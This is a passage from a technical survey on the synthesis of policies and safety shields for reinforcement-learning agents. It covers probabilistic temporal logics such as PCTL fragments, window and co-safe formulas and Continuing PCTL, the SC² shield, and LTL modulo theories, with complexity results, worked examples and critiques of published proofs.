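Qualitative PCTL keeps the nesting but allows only 0 and 1 as thresholds. It can express that the goal always remains possible from the ledge:

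$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\big[G(\text{ledge} \rightarrow \mathbb{P}_{>0}[F\,\text{goal}])\big].$$

It can't express a limit of 0.05 on the risk of falling, so it can't favour crawling over running, since both carry some risk.

Brázdil and colleagues give an algorithm for formulas built from "eventually, with probability 1", "eventually, with positive probability" and "always, with probability 1". It adds to each state a list of obligations the policy still has to meet. At each step the policy meets some of them and passes the rest on to the next states. If an obligation only requires that something remain possible, the policy can pass it to just one of the possible next states. The policy must not postpone any obligation forever, which amounts to visiting certain states infinitely often. Checking that condition takes time polynomial in the size of the enlarged model, which grows exponentially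 with the length of the formula. For deterministic policies with memory, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

Finite memory is enough for this fragment. In a finite Markov chain, whether a qualitative formula holds depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. A finite-memory policy therefore stays correct even if the designer's probability estimates are wrong, as long as the list of possible transitions is right.

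This benefit disappears once the formula can also include "always, with positive probability", as in the tally example. The policy in that example relies on the tally going up with probability 3/4. If the true probability were 1/2, the system would eventually stop with probability 1. Synthesis is still decidable. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if some policy satisfies a qualitative formula, one counter is enough memory to satisfy it.

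### Several limits without nesting

Designers often want several numerical limits at once, such as visiting the ledge with probability at least 0.5 and falling with probability at most 0.01. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows that linear programming is enough to compute a policy if no limit is nested inside another.

The variables are the expected numbers of times that the policy takes each action in each state. Write $d$, $l$, $r$ and $c$ for "detour", "ledge", "run" and "crawl". The agent acts once at the start, and its turns on the ledge consist of its arrival there plus every time it crawls and stays:

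$$d + l = 1, \qquad r + c = l + 0.49\,c.$$

The two limits are $l \ge 0.5$ and $0.1r + 0.01c \le 0.01$. One solution is $l = 0.5$, $r = 0$ and $c \approx 0.98$. Dividing each number by the total for its state gives the policy, which here is to toss a fair coin at the start and always crawl. Using visit counts as the unknowns keeps the constraints linear, whereas using action probabilities would introduce products of unknowns.

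The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. If the agent can pass through several of the relevant states in one run, the model also has to record which ones it has visited, so each additional limit can double the number of states.

The method can also show which limits are compatible before the designer commits to any. In an example by Etessami and colleagues, the first action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second, the second action reaches the second target with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first, and the third action reaches each target with probability 0.5. Choosing the first and third actions with equal probability reaches the first target with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.25. The exact trade-off curve can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, but approximating it takes polynomial time for any fixed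 accuracy.

Without nesting, a designer can't require that the agent have a 95% chance of reaching the goal whenever it is on the ledge.

### A limit that applies at every step

Global window PCTL allows a limit at every step, provided that the limit looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Bordais and Busatto-Gaston call a formula a window formula if every temporal operator in it has a deadline. A global window formula requires a window formula to hold in every state the agent can reach. For the ledge, a designer might write

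$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\big[G(\text{fall} \vee \mathbb{P}_{\le 0.02}[F^{\le 10}\,\text{fall}])\big].$$

Unless the agent has already fallen, its risk of falling within the next ten steps must never exceed 2%. Without "fall or", the first fall would break the rule, so the formula would forbid any risk of falling. An agent that takes the ledge and always crawls satisfies the rule, because its risk is at most 1/51, but one that crawls twice and then runs breaks it.

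The logic can't limit risk over unlimited time. In an environment where the danger never ends, an agent that runs a 2% risk in every ten steps has a probability of about 0.87 of falling within 1,000 steps.

Bordais and Busatto-Gaston also allow comparisons between probabilities in formulas. One of their examples requires that reaching a good state within five steps always be at least twice as likely as reaching a bad one within ten.

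#### Deterministic policies

Whether a window formula is true now depends only on what the policy does over the next $L$ steps, where $L$ is the largest sum of nested deadlines (10 in the ledge rule). A plan is the policy's decisions for those steps under every possible outcome. If the policy is deterministic, each state has only finitely many possible plans.

The algorithm lists, for each state, the plans that satisfy the window formula. It then deletes every plan that cannot continue. A plan can continue only if, after one step, the rest of it matches the beginning of a plan still listed for the new state. The algorithm repeats the deletion until the lists stop changing. The algorithm for safety games does the same with states instead of plans.

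For the waiting example, the lists are short:

| Plan | Chance of finishing within two steps | Satisfies the window formula | Plan that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | 3/4 | no | |
| fast, slow | 5/8 | yes | slow, fast |
| slow, fast | 5/8 | yes | fast, slow |
| slow, slow | 7/16 | no | |

Two plans remain, and following them in turn gives the alternating policy. If the rule also required a chance of at least 1/2 of finishing at every step, only "fast, slow" would satisfy the window formula. No plan would then start with "slow", so the algorithm would delete the only remaining plan and report that no deterministic policy exists.

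There can be doubly exponentially many plans, and the algorithm takes doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME). Bordais and Busatto-Gaston prove that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same method can test a rule before there is a model, by deciding whether some Markov chain satisfies a global window formula when all probabilities are fractions with denominators up to a given number.

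A shield could in principle use the list of surviving plans. The agent would declare a plan before each step, and the shield would accept it if it is on the list and matches what the agent declared earlier. This would guarantee that the agent follows the rule and would allow every deterministic policy that follows it. As with risk budgets, the agent would have to reveal its intentions, and the number of plans would probably limit the shield to very short windows.

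#### Randomised policies

The plans of a randomised policy contain real numbers, so each state has infinitely many possible plans. Each round of deletion is still computable, because statements about real numbers can describe the surviving plans, but the deletion may never finish.

In an example by Bordais and Busatto-Gaston, the rule amounts to always requiring the probability of choosing action $a$ now, times the probability of choosing $b$ at the next turn, to be at least 1/4. At every turn the agent must then choose $a$ with probability at least 1/4, which leaves at most 3/4 for $b$. That limit on $b$ means $a$ needs at least 1/3, which leaves at most 2/3 for $b$. Further rounds lower the limit on $b$ to 5/8, then 3/5, and so on, approaching 1/2 without ever reaching it. Always choosing each action with probability 1/2 satisfies the rule, but no round of the calculation establishes that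 a satisfying policy exists.

A person can see the limit of that sequence, but in general this also fails, because for some rules no statement of this kind about real numbers describes the plans that survive every round.

Bordais and Busatto-Gaston prove that synthesis is undecidable here, using the encoding described earlier, which stores both counters of a program in a single random choice. Counters of 2 and 1 become the probability 5/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/72. Each instruction becomes a small piece of the MDP, with a window formula that forces the next stored probability to be correct. Adding one to the first counter, for example, halves the probability to 5/144. In the piece for the halting instruction, no policy can satisfy the formula, so a satisfying policy exists exactly when the program runs forever. Deterministic policies can't store counters this way, because only finitely many plans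 fit into a window.

The repetition is essential, because if a window formula has to hold only at the start, synthesis is decidable in exponential space, even for randomised policies.

The proof compares probabilities with each other, which plain PCTL can't do, but this feature is probably dispensable. Suppose chance sends half the runs to one choice, where the policy picks "yes" with probability $p$, and half to a later choice, where it picks "yes" with probability $p'$. The probability of "yes" at the first choice or "no" at the second is

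$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1 - p'),$$

which equals 1/2 exactly when $p' = p$. With an extra coin toss before the first choice, it equals 1/2 exactly when $p' = p/2$. Ordinary thresholds with deadlines can therefore copy a stored number or halve it.

#### Confirming that a rule is impossible

Synthesis of randomised policies is coRE-complete for global window formulas that are flat and non-strict. A window formula is flat if none of its thresholds is nested inside another, and non-strict if its thresholds use only "at least", "at most" or "exactly". An algorithm can confirm every case in which no randomised policy satisfies the formula, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which one does.

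The algorithm uses the same repeated deletion. For these formulas, the surviving plans form a closed and bounded set after each round. If no point belongs to every set in a shrinking sequence of closed and bounded sets, one of the sets must be empty. So if no policy exists, some round leaves the initial state without any plan, and the algorithm can stop.

This argument fails for strict thresholds. For every $n$ there is a number greater than 0 and at most $1/n$, but no single number works for all $n$. With such thresholds, the problem becomes highly undecidable.

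A designer can therefore prove that a rule is impossible to keep in a given environment, and hence that no shield can guarantee it. But the designer has no general way to prove that a rule is possible to keep. If the algorithm has run for a week without finishing, the rule may be satisfiable, or the algorithm may refute it in the next round.

The unfinished computation can still be useful. A plan that survives $n$ rounds can continue for $n$ more steps without breaking the rule, which is enough for an agent whose episodes never last longer than $n$ steps. While the computation runs, the designer can also search for a deterministic policy, or for randomised ones with more and more memory, and any success settles the question. On some instances neither the computation nor the search ever stops, because otherwise running both would decide an undecidable problem.

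### Formulas that finitely many steps can confirm

A co-safe PCTL formula is the negation of a safety formula. It is easier to confirm that it is true than that it is false, because finitely many steps are enough to show that it is true. "The agent reaches the goal with probability more than 0.95" is co-safe, but the same formula with "at least 0.95" is not, because the probability might approach 0.95 without reaching it in any finite number of steps.

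Formulas with deadlines may use any threshold, so a limit on the risk of falling within the next 100 steps is co-safe, but a limit on the risk of ever falling is not. Formulas can also be nested. One example requires that, with probability more than 0.99, whenever a robot's battery is empty during the first $m$ steps, it is certain to recharge within $n$ steps.

*Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-safe Objectives* (Song, Feng and Zhang, 2015) gives an algorithm for finding deterministic policies with memory. The algorithm unfolds the MDP into a tree of histories, tries every deterministic policy on that tree, and extends the tree if none works. A bound on the depth determines when the search can stop, but for the four-state ledge example this bound is more than $10^{80}$ steps. The running time is triply exponential.

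Song and colleagues also state that synthesis is decidable for randomised policies, and Ohlmann and colleagues list it as decidable, but the proof seems to have a gap.

 

The proof shows that if any policy works, there is a working policy whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/D$ for some whole number $D$. It gives no upper limit on $D$, so a search through $D = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ can confirm that a policy exists but cannot rule one out.

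Whether some policy satisfies a co-safe PCTL formula may well be undecidable. Copying and halving a simulated program's stored numbers takes only probability thresholds with deadlines, which co-safe PCTL allows. A co-safe formula can then require a positive chance that every stored number is correct until the program halts. If this sketch is right, a satisfying policy exists exactly when the program halts.

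### Complexity, and which methods have produced shields

| Formulas | Policies | Method | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of PCTL | memoryless, deterministic | try every policy | NP-complete |
| all of PCTL | memoryless, randomised | theory of the real numbers | in EXPTIME |
| PCTL and beyond (PCTL\*) | memory fixed in advance | tableau, then nonlinear equations | decidable, no bound given |
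| thresholds 0 and 1 (2006 fragment) | deterministic with memory | track obligations | EXPTIME-complete |
| unnested limits joined by "and" | randomised with memory | linear programming | polynomial in the size of the MDP |
| global window | deterministic with memory | delete plans that can't continue | in 2EXPTIME, EXPTIME-hard |
| global window, flat and non-strict | randomised with memory | the same deletion | coRE-complete |
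| co-safe | deterministic with memory | unfold and search | in 3EXPTIME |
| co-safe | randomised with memory | search through denominators | published as decidable, but doubtful |

Working shields have come only from the simplest cases in this table. Classical shields enforce the qualitative formula "never, with probability 1". Probabilistic shields enforce a single unnested probability bound. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* takes a PCTL safety property and one threshold, and compares each action's risk with that threshold, so it never has to find one policy for several nested thresholds. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves its guarantees for a single probability bound.

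The tableau method had no implementation when the paper appeared, and the work on co-safe and global window formulas is theoretical. Linear programming for several limits is practical, but it produces a single policy, and using that policy as a shield would override everything the agent has learned. None of these methods gives a usable shield for nested limits strictly between 0 and 1 over unlimited time. CPCTL is meant to fill this gap.

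## Continuing PCTL and the shield built on it

Ohlmann and colleagues introduced Continuing PCTL (CPCTL) in November 2025, along with an algorithm that finds a policy whenever the agent can meet the rule with some margin. The algorithm does not decide every case, but it was enough to build a shield on.

### What the fragment allows

CPCTL has the following grammar:

$$\Phi ::= a \mid \neg a \mid \Phi \wedge \Phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi] \qquad\qquad \varphi ::= \Phi_1\,W\,(\Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2)$$

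Safe PCTL also has "or", "next" and an unrestricted "weak until". In CPCTL, the condition $\Phi_1$ must still hold at the moment when $\Phi_2$ becomes true, or hold forever if $\Phi_2$ never does. If $\Phi_2$ is a contradiction, the path formula is simply $G\,\Phi_1$, so CPCTL can express several avoidance limits joined by "and". It can also nest them:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}\big[G\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.6}[G\,\neg\text{unsafe}]\big].$$

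The formula means that, with probability at least $q$, the agent never enters a situation in which its chance of staying safe is below 0.6. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC²*, suggest that a human might take over in such situations.

The literal projection of a CPCTL formula is formed by deleting the probability operators and keeping only the $\Phi_1$ part of each "weak until". The projection of the formula above is "not unsafe". A threshold of 0 imposes no condition, so its projection is empty. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that a state satisfying a formula also satisfies its projection, and that a formula is true if its projection is certain to hold forever. An agent can therefore put off satisfying the formula for as long as it keeps the projection true, which is why the logic is called "continuing".

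These two facts also imply that CPCTL can't express some rules, such as "whenever the agent is on the ledge, its chance of never falling is at least 95%". This rule holds in some states on the ledge and some states off it, so the projection can't mention the ledge. The same goes for "fall" and every other proposition, so the projection is empty. An empty projection always holds, so a CPCTL formula for this rule would be true in every state, but the rule is false in some states.

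Nesting also has no effect when the outer threshold is 1, and the formula then means the same as the classical "never, with probability 1". An agent that must be certain never to enter a situation with a poor chance of staying safe must also be certain never to enter an unsafe state, where that chance is 0.

### Why nesting matters

A flat (unnested) formula depends only on how likely each sequence of labels is. Nested formulas can tell apart models that agree on all of those probabilities. Consider two Markov chains that both reach an unsafe state at the second step with probability 0.4:

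| Chain | First step | Chance of staying safe from there | Chance of never being in a situation below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always the same state | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | one of two states, with probability 0.5 each | 1 or 0.2 | 0.5 |

With $q = 0.55$, chain A satisfies the nested formula and chain B doesn't. No flat formula separates them.

Ohlmann and colleagues also state that some CPCTL formulas have no flat equivalent, but their published proof doesn't work. It uses the formula

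$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\big[c\;W\;\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1/2}[c\;W\,(c \wedge a)]\big],$$

which is equivalent to its own inner part. If the agent is certain to keep $c$ true until its chance is at least 1/2, its chance is already at least 1/2 at the start. This follows from a lemma in the same paper. The theorem itself is correct, as the two chains show.

Nesting can also change which policy is best. In an example by Ohlmann and colleagues, both thresholds are 7/12 and the agent chooses between two routes:

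| Route | What happens | Chance of avoiding the bad state | Chance of never being in a situation below 7/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | safe with probability 1/2, otherwise a junction where safe and bad are equally likely | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| right | safe with probability 2/3, otherwise bad | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The paper's text labels different states as bad, but its figure and results fit this version. The left route is less likely to reach the bad state, but half its runs pass through the junction, where the chance of staying safe is only 1/2, so it violates the nested formula. The right route satisfies the formula. An algorithm that minimises the risk of reaching the bad state before checking the nested formula would choose the left route and wrongly conclude that no policy satisfies the formula.

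### Replacing the formula with local checks

The method adds to each state of the MDP a truth value μ, either 0 or 1, for each state subformula and a counter ν, between 0 and 1, for each path subformula. The counter is the minimum probability with which the path subformula must hold from that state. When the agent acts, it also chooses the truth values and counters for every possible next state. A single avoidance limit needs one counter, which works like the risk budget described earlier, except that it tracks the probability of staying safe instead of the risk.

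Two sets of conditions keep these numbers honest. State compatibility concerns the numbers within one state:

- A proposition may have truth value 1 only if the state has that label.
- "Φ and Ψ" may have truth value 1 only if both parts do.
- $\mathbb{P}_{\ge p}[\varphi]$ may have truth value 1 only if the counter for φ is at least $p$.

Path compatibility links a state to its successors. For $\Phi_1\,W\,(\Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2)$, it requires

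$$\nu \le \max\Big(\mu_1 \sum_{a}\sum_{s'} \delta(a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s'),\;\; \mu_1\mu_2\Big),$$

where $\delta(a)$ is the probability with which the agent takes action $a$. If $\Phi_1$ has truth value 0, the counter must be 0. If both parts have truth value 1, the counter can be as high as 1. Otherwise it can't exceed the average of the next counters.

In the example with two routes, these are the highest counters the agent can choose:

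| Situation | Counter for avoiding the bad state | Counter for the nested requirement |
|---|---|---|
| on the left route, before the junction | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| at the junction | 1/2 | 0, because 1/2 is below 7/12 |
| on the right route | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| safe final state | 1 | 1 |
| bad final state | 0 | 0 |

Ohlmann and colleagues prove in their coherence theorem that if a policy meets both sets of conditions in every state it can reach, all its promises are true. This means that each path formula holds with at least the probability on its counter, and each subformula with truth value 1 is satisfied.

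The proof works from the innermost subformulas outwards. For a "weak until", it shows by induction on $k$ that the probability of getting through $k$ steps without a violation is at least the value of the counter. A run satisfies "weak until" exactly when it gets through every finite number of steps without a violation, so the bound also holds in the limit. The same argument would fail for "eventually", because an agent could loop forever without reaching the goal, keep promising to reach it with probability 1, and still pass every local check.

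The theorem covers all of safe PCTL, with similar conditions for "or" and "next". Only the algorithm that searches for suitable numbers is restricted to CPCTL.

### Finding the counters by value iteration

Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state, while CPCTL value iteration stores a set of achievable combinations of truth values and counters, because raising one counter may mean lowering another, as on the two routes.

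In the starting sets, a counter is 1 if the agent can keep the literal projection true forever with certainty, and 0 otherwise. In each round, the algorithm considers every distribution over actions and every choice of one combination per successor from the previous round. It calculates the resulting combinations and keeps those that no other combination improves on. It stops when a combination for the initial state meets all the thresholds.

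Suppose an agent begins on the ledge and the rule is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}\big[G\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}[G\,\neg\text{fall}]\big].$$

The table follows the plans that crawl a fixed number of times and then run.

| Round | Plan | Inner counter: never falling | Outer counter: never in a situation below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | crawl once, then run | 0.941 | 0 |
| 3 | crawl twice, then run | 0.961 | 0.500 |
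| 4 | crawl three times, then run | 0.971 | 0.745 |
| 5 | crawl four times, then run | 0.976 | 0.865 |
| 6 | crawl five times, then run | 0.978 | 0.924 |
| 7 | crawl six times, then run | 0.979 | 0.953 |

The algorithm stops after round 7. Its sets also contain plans that randomise between running and crawling, but none reaches 0.95 sooner. In round 3, the outer counter is only 0.5 because, as before, the rest of the plan is too risky after one crawl.

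The resulting policy stores its current combination of counters and updates it after every step. It needs only finite memory because the algorithm has run for finitely many rounds.

Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7×7 grid and a 9×10 grid. A robot has to reach a goal without sliding over the unsafe edges. A wall divides the grid, and the ground is more slippery on the left than on the right. The inner threshold was 0.6, and the algorithm maximised the outer probability.

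In the smaller grid, the best policy takes the right-hand corridor. The robot's average risk of reaching an edge is higher there than in the left-hand corridor, but it is less likely to get into a high-risk situation. In the larger grid, the wall has a hole, and the best policy depends on which side the robot has slid to.

The trade-off curve between the two counters was not convex in the larger grid. Mixing a policy just above the inner threshold with one below it can bring the average below the threshold, which drops the outer counter to 0. The algorithm therefore can't fill in the curve with straight lines between the points it has found.

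The experiments show that the method works on small examples. There was no other algorithm for CPCTL to compare it with.

### What the algorithm decides

Ohlmann and colleagues describe their algorithm as sound and complete, and say that it solves the decidability problem under an extra assumption. The assumption, a generalised form of Slater's condition from optimisation theory, is that some policy would still satisfy the formula if every threshold were slightly higher. What they prove is this:

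- Every combination the algorithm finds is achievable, so any policy it returns satisfies the formula.
- If the formula can be satisfied with slack in every threshold, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and returns a policy.

The number of rounds has no general bound. The second result never applies to a formula with a threshold of 1, because no probability can exceed 1, but the starting sets may still yield a policy.

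The proof uses the slack to replace a policy that may need infinite memory with a similar one that needs only finite memory. Under a finite-memory policy, almost every run that satisfies a "weak until" reaches either a state where $\Phi_1$ no longer has to hold or one from which $\Phi_1$ is certain to hold forever. The algorithm can find both kinds of run in finitely many rounds.

The published loop stops only when it finds a policy that satisfies the specification, so it never ends if no such policy exists. It can also run forever when a policy exists but meets a threshold with no margin. In the ledge example, the outer counter approaches 50/51 without reaching it. If the outer threshold is exactly 50/51, always crawling satisfies the rule, but the algorithm never confirms this.

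The algorithm is therefore not a decision procedure for CPCTL. It confirms every yes with slack and can't confirm any no.

The coherence theorem suggests a second procedure, which Ohlmann and colleagues don't give, for detecting that no policy exists. It starts with every combination of truth values and counters in every state, and repeatedly deletes those that the remaining combinations can't support. The thresholds are all of the form "at least", so the sets stay closed and bounded. If no policy exists, some round of deletion leaves the initial state without a suitable combination, by the argument that Bordais and Busatto-Gaston use for window formulas.

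On the ledge, the highest outer counter would fall from 1 to 0.99 and then to about 0.985, which rules out a threshold of 0.99. With the inner threshold still at 0.95, the two procedures would do the following:

| Outer threshold | Does a policy exist? | Value iteration | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes, with slack | finds one in round 7 | never stops |
| 50/51 | yes, without slack | never stops | never stops |
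| 0.99 | no | never stops | proves it |

If this is right, only the borderline cases remain undecided, and a designer can avoid those by accepting a small tolerance. The designer runs the deletion on the original rule and, at the same time, value iteration on a copy with every threshold lowered by 0.001. If no policy satisfies the original rule, the deletion stops. Otherwise the copy has slack, and value iteration stops. The designer therefore always gets either a proof that no policy satisfies the rule or a policy that misses each threshold by at most 0.001. For a shield, that is nearly as good as a decision procedure, although either computation could take a very long time.

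Ohlmann and colleagues list synthesis for safe PCTL as a whole as open. The deletion should work there too, since the coherence theorem covers the whole fragment. An algorithm could then confirm every case where no policy satisfies the formula. Confirming every case where some policy does is probably impossible, if the earlier sketch that encodes a program running forever in a safe PCTL formula is correct. The version published at AAMAS 2026 adds that the problem is NP-hard for memoryless policies.

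Song and colleagues' work on co-safe PCTL doesn't settle the question either. The negation of a safe formula is co-safe, but showing that no policy satisfies a safe formula means showing that every policy satisfies its negation. Co-safe synthesis only determines whether some policy does.

### From a policy to a shield

SC², the shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues presented in July 2026, lets the agent choose among all the promises it could keep instead of imposing a single policy. It requires an MDP with known transition probabilities.

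Before training, an algorithm computes a set $V(s)$ of achievable combinations for each state. At each step of training and deployment, the agent submits a distribution over actions, along with counters for every action and every state that action might lead to. These counters determine the truth values. The shield accepts the submission if the new combinations are in the stored sets and the average of the new counters supports the current ones.

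The shield restricts distributions because the rule may allow an action only some of the time. On the two routes, suppose the left one earns more reward. If the agent takes it with probability $x$, its chance of satisfying the nested requirement is

$$\tfrac12\,x + \tfrac23\,(1-x),$$

which is at least 7/12 as long as $x \le 1/2$. The shield lets the agent go left up to half the time. A shield that had to allow or forbid the left route outright would either break the rule or lose that reward.

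The agent never gets stuck as long as every combination in the stored sets is supported by combinations in those sets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such sets inductive, but their printed definition reverses the inclusion. Taken literally, it would allow the set of all conceivable promises, including impossible ones. The proofs use the correct version.

The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a neural network to propose actions. At first, most of the network's proposals would break the shield's conditions, so the implementation mixes each one with a proposal known to be acceptable, in proportions that make the result acceptable too. The network's proposals are also random, so the agent may make different promises each time it is in the same situation. A separate theorem shows that choosing at random among acceptable proposals still keeps every promise.

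Every policy the agent uses in training therefore satisfies the rule, which is what Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mean by safety at all times. Individual episodes can still be unsafe. Under the nested rule with an inner threshold of 0.6 and $q = 0.5$, the agent must have at least a 60% chance of staying safe at the start, so up to 40% of episodes may reach an unsafe state. With $q = 0.9$, at most 10% may. Once the agent reaches a situation that breaks the inner limit, the outer counter is 0 and this rule no longer protects it, so a human takeover at that point would make sense.

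### Does the shield still allow the best policy?

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the rule. The proof assumes that the stored sets contain every achievable combination, but the first step of their algorithm requires only inductive sets, which may be smaller. The shield is still safe with smaller sets, because inductive sets contain only achievable combinations. However, the best policy under the shield may then earn less reward than the best policy that satisfies the rule.

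Suppose an agent at the start of the ledge example earns a reward for visiting the ledge, and the rule is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.99}\big[G\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}[G\,\neg\text{fall}]\big].$$

With the exact sets, the agent can take the ledge with probability 0.51 and always crawl. If the shield stores only the ledge combinations from the seven-round table, the best outer counter at the ledge is 0.953. The agent can then take the ledge with probability only about 0.21, so it loses more than half the reward it could have earned.

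More rounds would close this gap, but they don't close every such gap. If the inner threshold is exactly 50/51, always crawling still satisfies it, and the best safe policy still takes the ledge with probability 0.51. But after any finite number of rounds, the inner counter on the ledge is below 50/51 and the outer counter is 0, so the shield allows the ledge with probability at most 0.01. The claim of optimality is therefore correct for the exact sets, but it doesn't automatically hold for sets that value iteration has computed from below. PPO may also fail to find the best policy that the shield allows.

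### Experiments with the shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents in four environments with an inner threshold of 0.6 and outer thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Environment | Size | Reward | Training runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | buffer for 20 packets | −1 whenever the buffer is empty | 3 |
| Colour bomb | 15×15 grid with unreliable moves | +1 for reaching a yellow, blue or pink region | 3 |
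| Mini-Pacman | 8×10 grid, one ghost | +1 for each coin | 3 |
| Pacman | 15×19 grid, one ghost | +1 for each coin | 5 |

In the colour bomb grid, the unsafe states are the squares with bombs. In media streaming, a state is unsafe once the agent has used the fast download rate for more than half the length of an episode. Packets leave the buffer with probability 0.7 per step and arrive with probability 0.9 at the fast rate and 0.1 at the slow rate. The agent would need to use the fast rate three-quarters of the time to keep the buffer level steady, so the reward conflicts with the safety rule.

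The Pacman model has more than 100,000 states, even though it leaves out the coins, which affect only the reward. This is the best evidence that the method is practical beyond toy problems, especially since the experiments ran on a laptop processor.

The results are learning curves for the reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues didn't compare the shield with an unshielded agent or any other shield, and they relied on the proof instead of measuring how often episodes became unsafe. They also don't report how long the stored sets took to compute. The most useful addition would have been a comparison with a shield for the flat rule $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.9}[G\,\neg\text{unsafe}]$, which is weaker than the nested rule with $q = 0.9$. It would have shown how much reward the agent loses under the nested limit and how often that limit keeps it out of situations that the flat rule permits.

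## Safety formulas over real numbers

The shields described so far need a model with finitely many states, but a robot's speed and its distance from a wall are real numbers. LTL modulo theories lets a designer write rules about such numbers by keeping the temporal operators of LTL and replacing propositions with constraints such as "speed < 2.5". Whether the existence of a shield is still decidable depends mainly on whether a constraint can compare a number with its value at an earlier step.

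### Numbers in place of propositions

The "theory" in the name is a set of numbers together with the operations and comparisons that constraints may use, such as the integers with addition. Each variable belongs to one of two players, the environment or the system (the agent and its shield). At each step, the environment picks values for its variables, such as sensor readings, and the system then picks values for its own. A formula is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does.

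This is a game like the safety game for ordinary LTL, except that each player has infinitely many possible moves. Neither game has probabilities, so a rule can't limit the risk of a collision to 1%. Over the real numbers, this can make a shield even stricter than in a finite MDP. A gust of wind of speed exactly 0.6 may have probability zero, but the shield still has to guard against it, and so may block an agent that satisfies the rule with probability 1. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, leave probabilistic versions to future work.

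### Turning the constraints into an ordinary game

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories*, use an example with two rules. The environment picks $x$, the system picks $y$, and at every step:

- if $x < 2$, then $y > 1$ at the next step;
- if $x \ge 2$, then $y < x$ now.

Over the integers, the environment wins by picking 1 and then 2, because no integer lies strictly between them. Over the real numbers, the system wins by always picking 1.5. If the second rule were $y \le x$, the system could win in both cases by always picking 2.

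An algorithm can discover this because only three constraints matter ($x<2$, $y>1$ and $y<x$), and each is either true or false. The method of Rodríguez and Sánchez, Boolean abstraction, replaces them with propositions. That alone would give the system too much power, since it could declare $y>1$ and $y<x$ both true when $x$ is 2. So the method also works out which combinations the system can bring about for each value of $x$. Over the integers, there are three cases:

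| Environment's choice | $y>1$ and $y<x$ | $y>1$ and $y\ge x$ | $y\le 1$ and $y<x$ | $y\le 1$ and $y\ge x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x<2$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $x=2$ | no | yes | yes | no |
| $x>2$ | yes | yes | yes | no |

To find these cases, the algorithm uses a solver to check whether there is an $x$ for which exactly a given set of combinations is possible. It adds the results to the formula and passes the formula to an ordinary LTL synthesis tool. In the resulting game, the environment picks "$x<2$" and then "$x=2$". The two rules now require $y>1$ and $y<x$, which the table rules out. Over the real numbers, $y=1.5$ would satisfy both requirements.

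Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that the new formula is realizable exactly when the original is. Realizability is therefore decidable for any theory in which a solver can decide all statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...". These theories include the integers with addition and the real numbers with addition and multiplication.

The abstraction can require a lot of computation, because $n$ constraints give $2^n$ combinations and $2^{2^n}$ sets of combinations to test. That is 256 sets for three constraints and about 4.3 billion for five. Faster versions skip cases that are worse for the environment than others. In the table, $x=2$ leaves the system with fewer options than $x>2$, so the algorithm can ignore $x>2$.

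### Getting numbers back at run time

The solved game determines only which constraints should be true, but a robot needs actual numbers. In the integer version of the example with $y \le x$, suppose $x$ was 1 and is now 2, and the agent proposes $y=5$. The shield looks up the case for $x=2$ and finds that the only winning combination is $y>1$ and $y\le x$. Since 5 violates $y\le x$, the shield uses a solver to find an integer that satisfies both constraints, and gets 2.

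Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues also let the designer ask for the safe value closest to the agent's proposal. Such a value always exists over the integers, but it may not exist over the real numbers. If the rule is $y<2$ and the agent proposes 5, for example, 1.9 is safe, 1.99 is closer, and 1.999 is closer still. The designer then has to accept a small tolerance.

A shield can follow one winning strategy, in which case the agent can only choose among numbers that fit the combination the strategy picks. It can instead use the whole winning region, which takes longer to compute but lets the shield override the agent less often.

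Skipping cases in the abstraction also makes the shield stricter. In the version with $y\le x$, the algorithm can skip $x\le 0$ because $x=1$ leaves the system fewer options. An agent that answers $x=0$ with $y=1$ on the first step breaks no rule. But the shield treats 0 as if it were 1, so no $y$ could then be both at most 1 and greater than $x$, and the shield overrides the agent. The shortcut doesn't change whether a shield exists, but it does change which actions the most permissive shield allows.

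On 13 test specifications, the shield took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce a number, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the only earlier method that could handle such specifications.

### Comparing a value with an earlier one

The rules in the example link one step to the next, but a finite memory is enough because the system only has to remember whether $x$ was below 2. It may not be enough if a constraint can refer to the exact earlier value of $x$.

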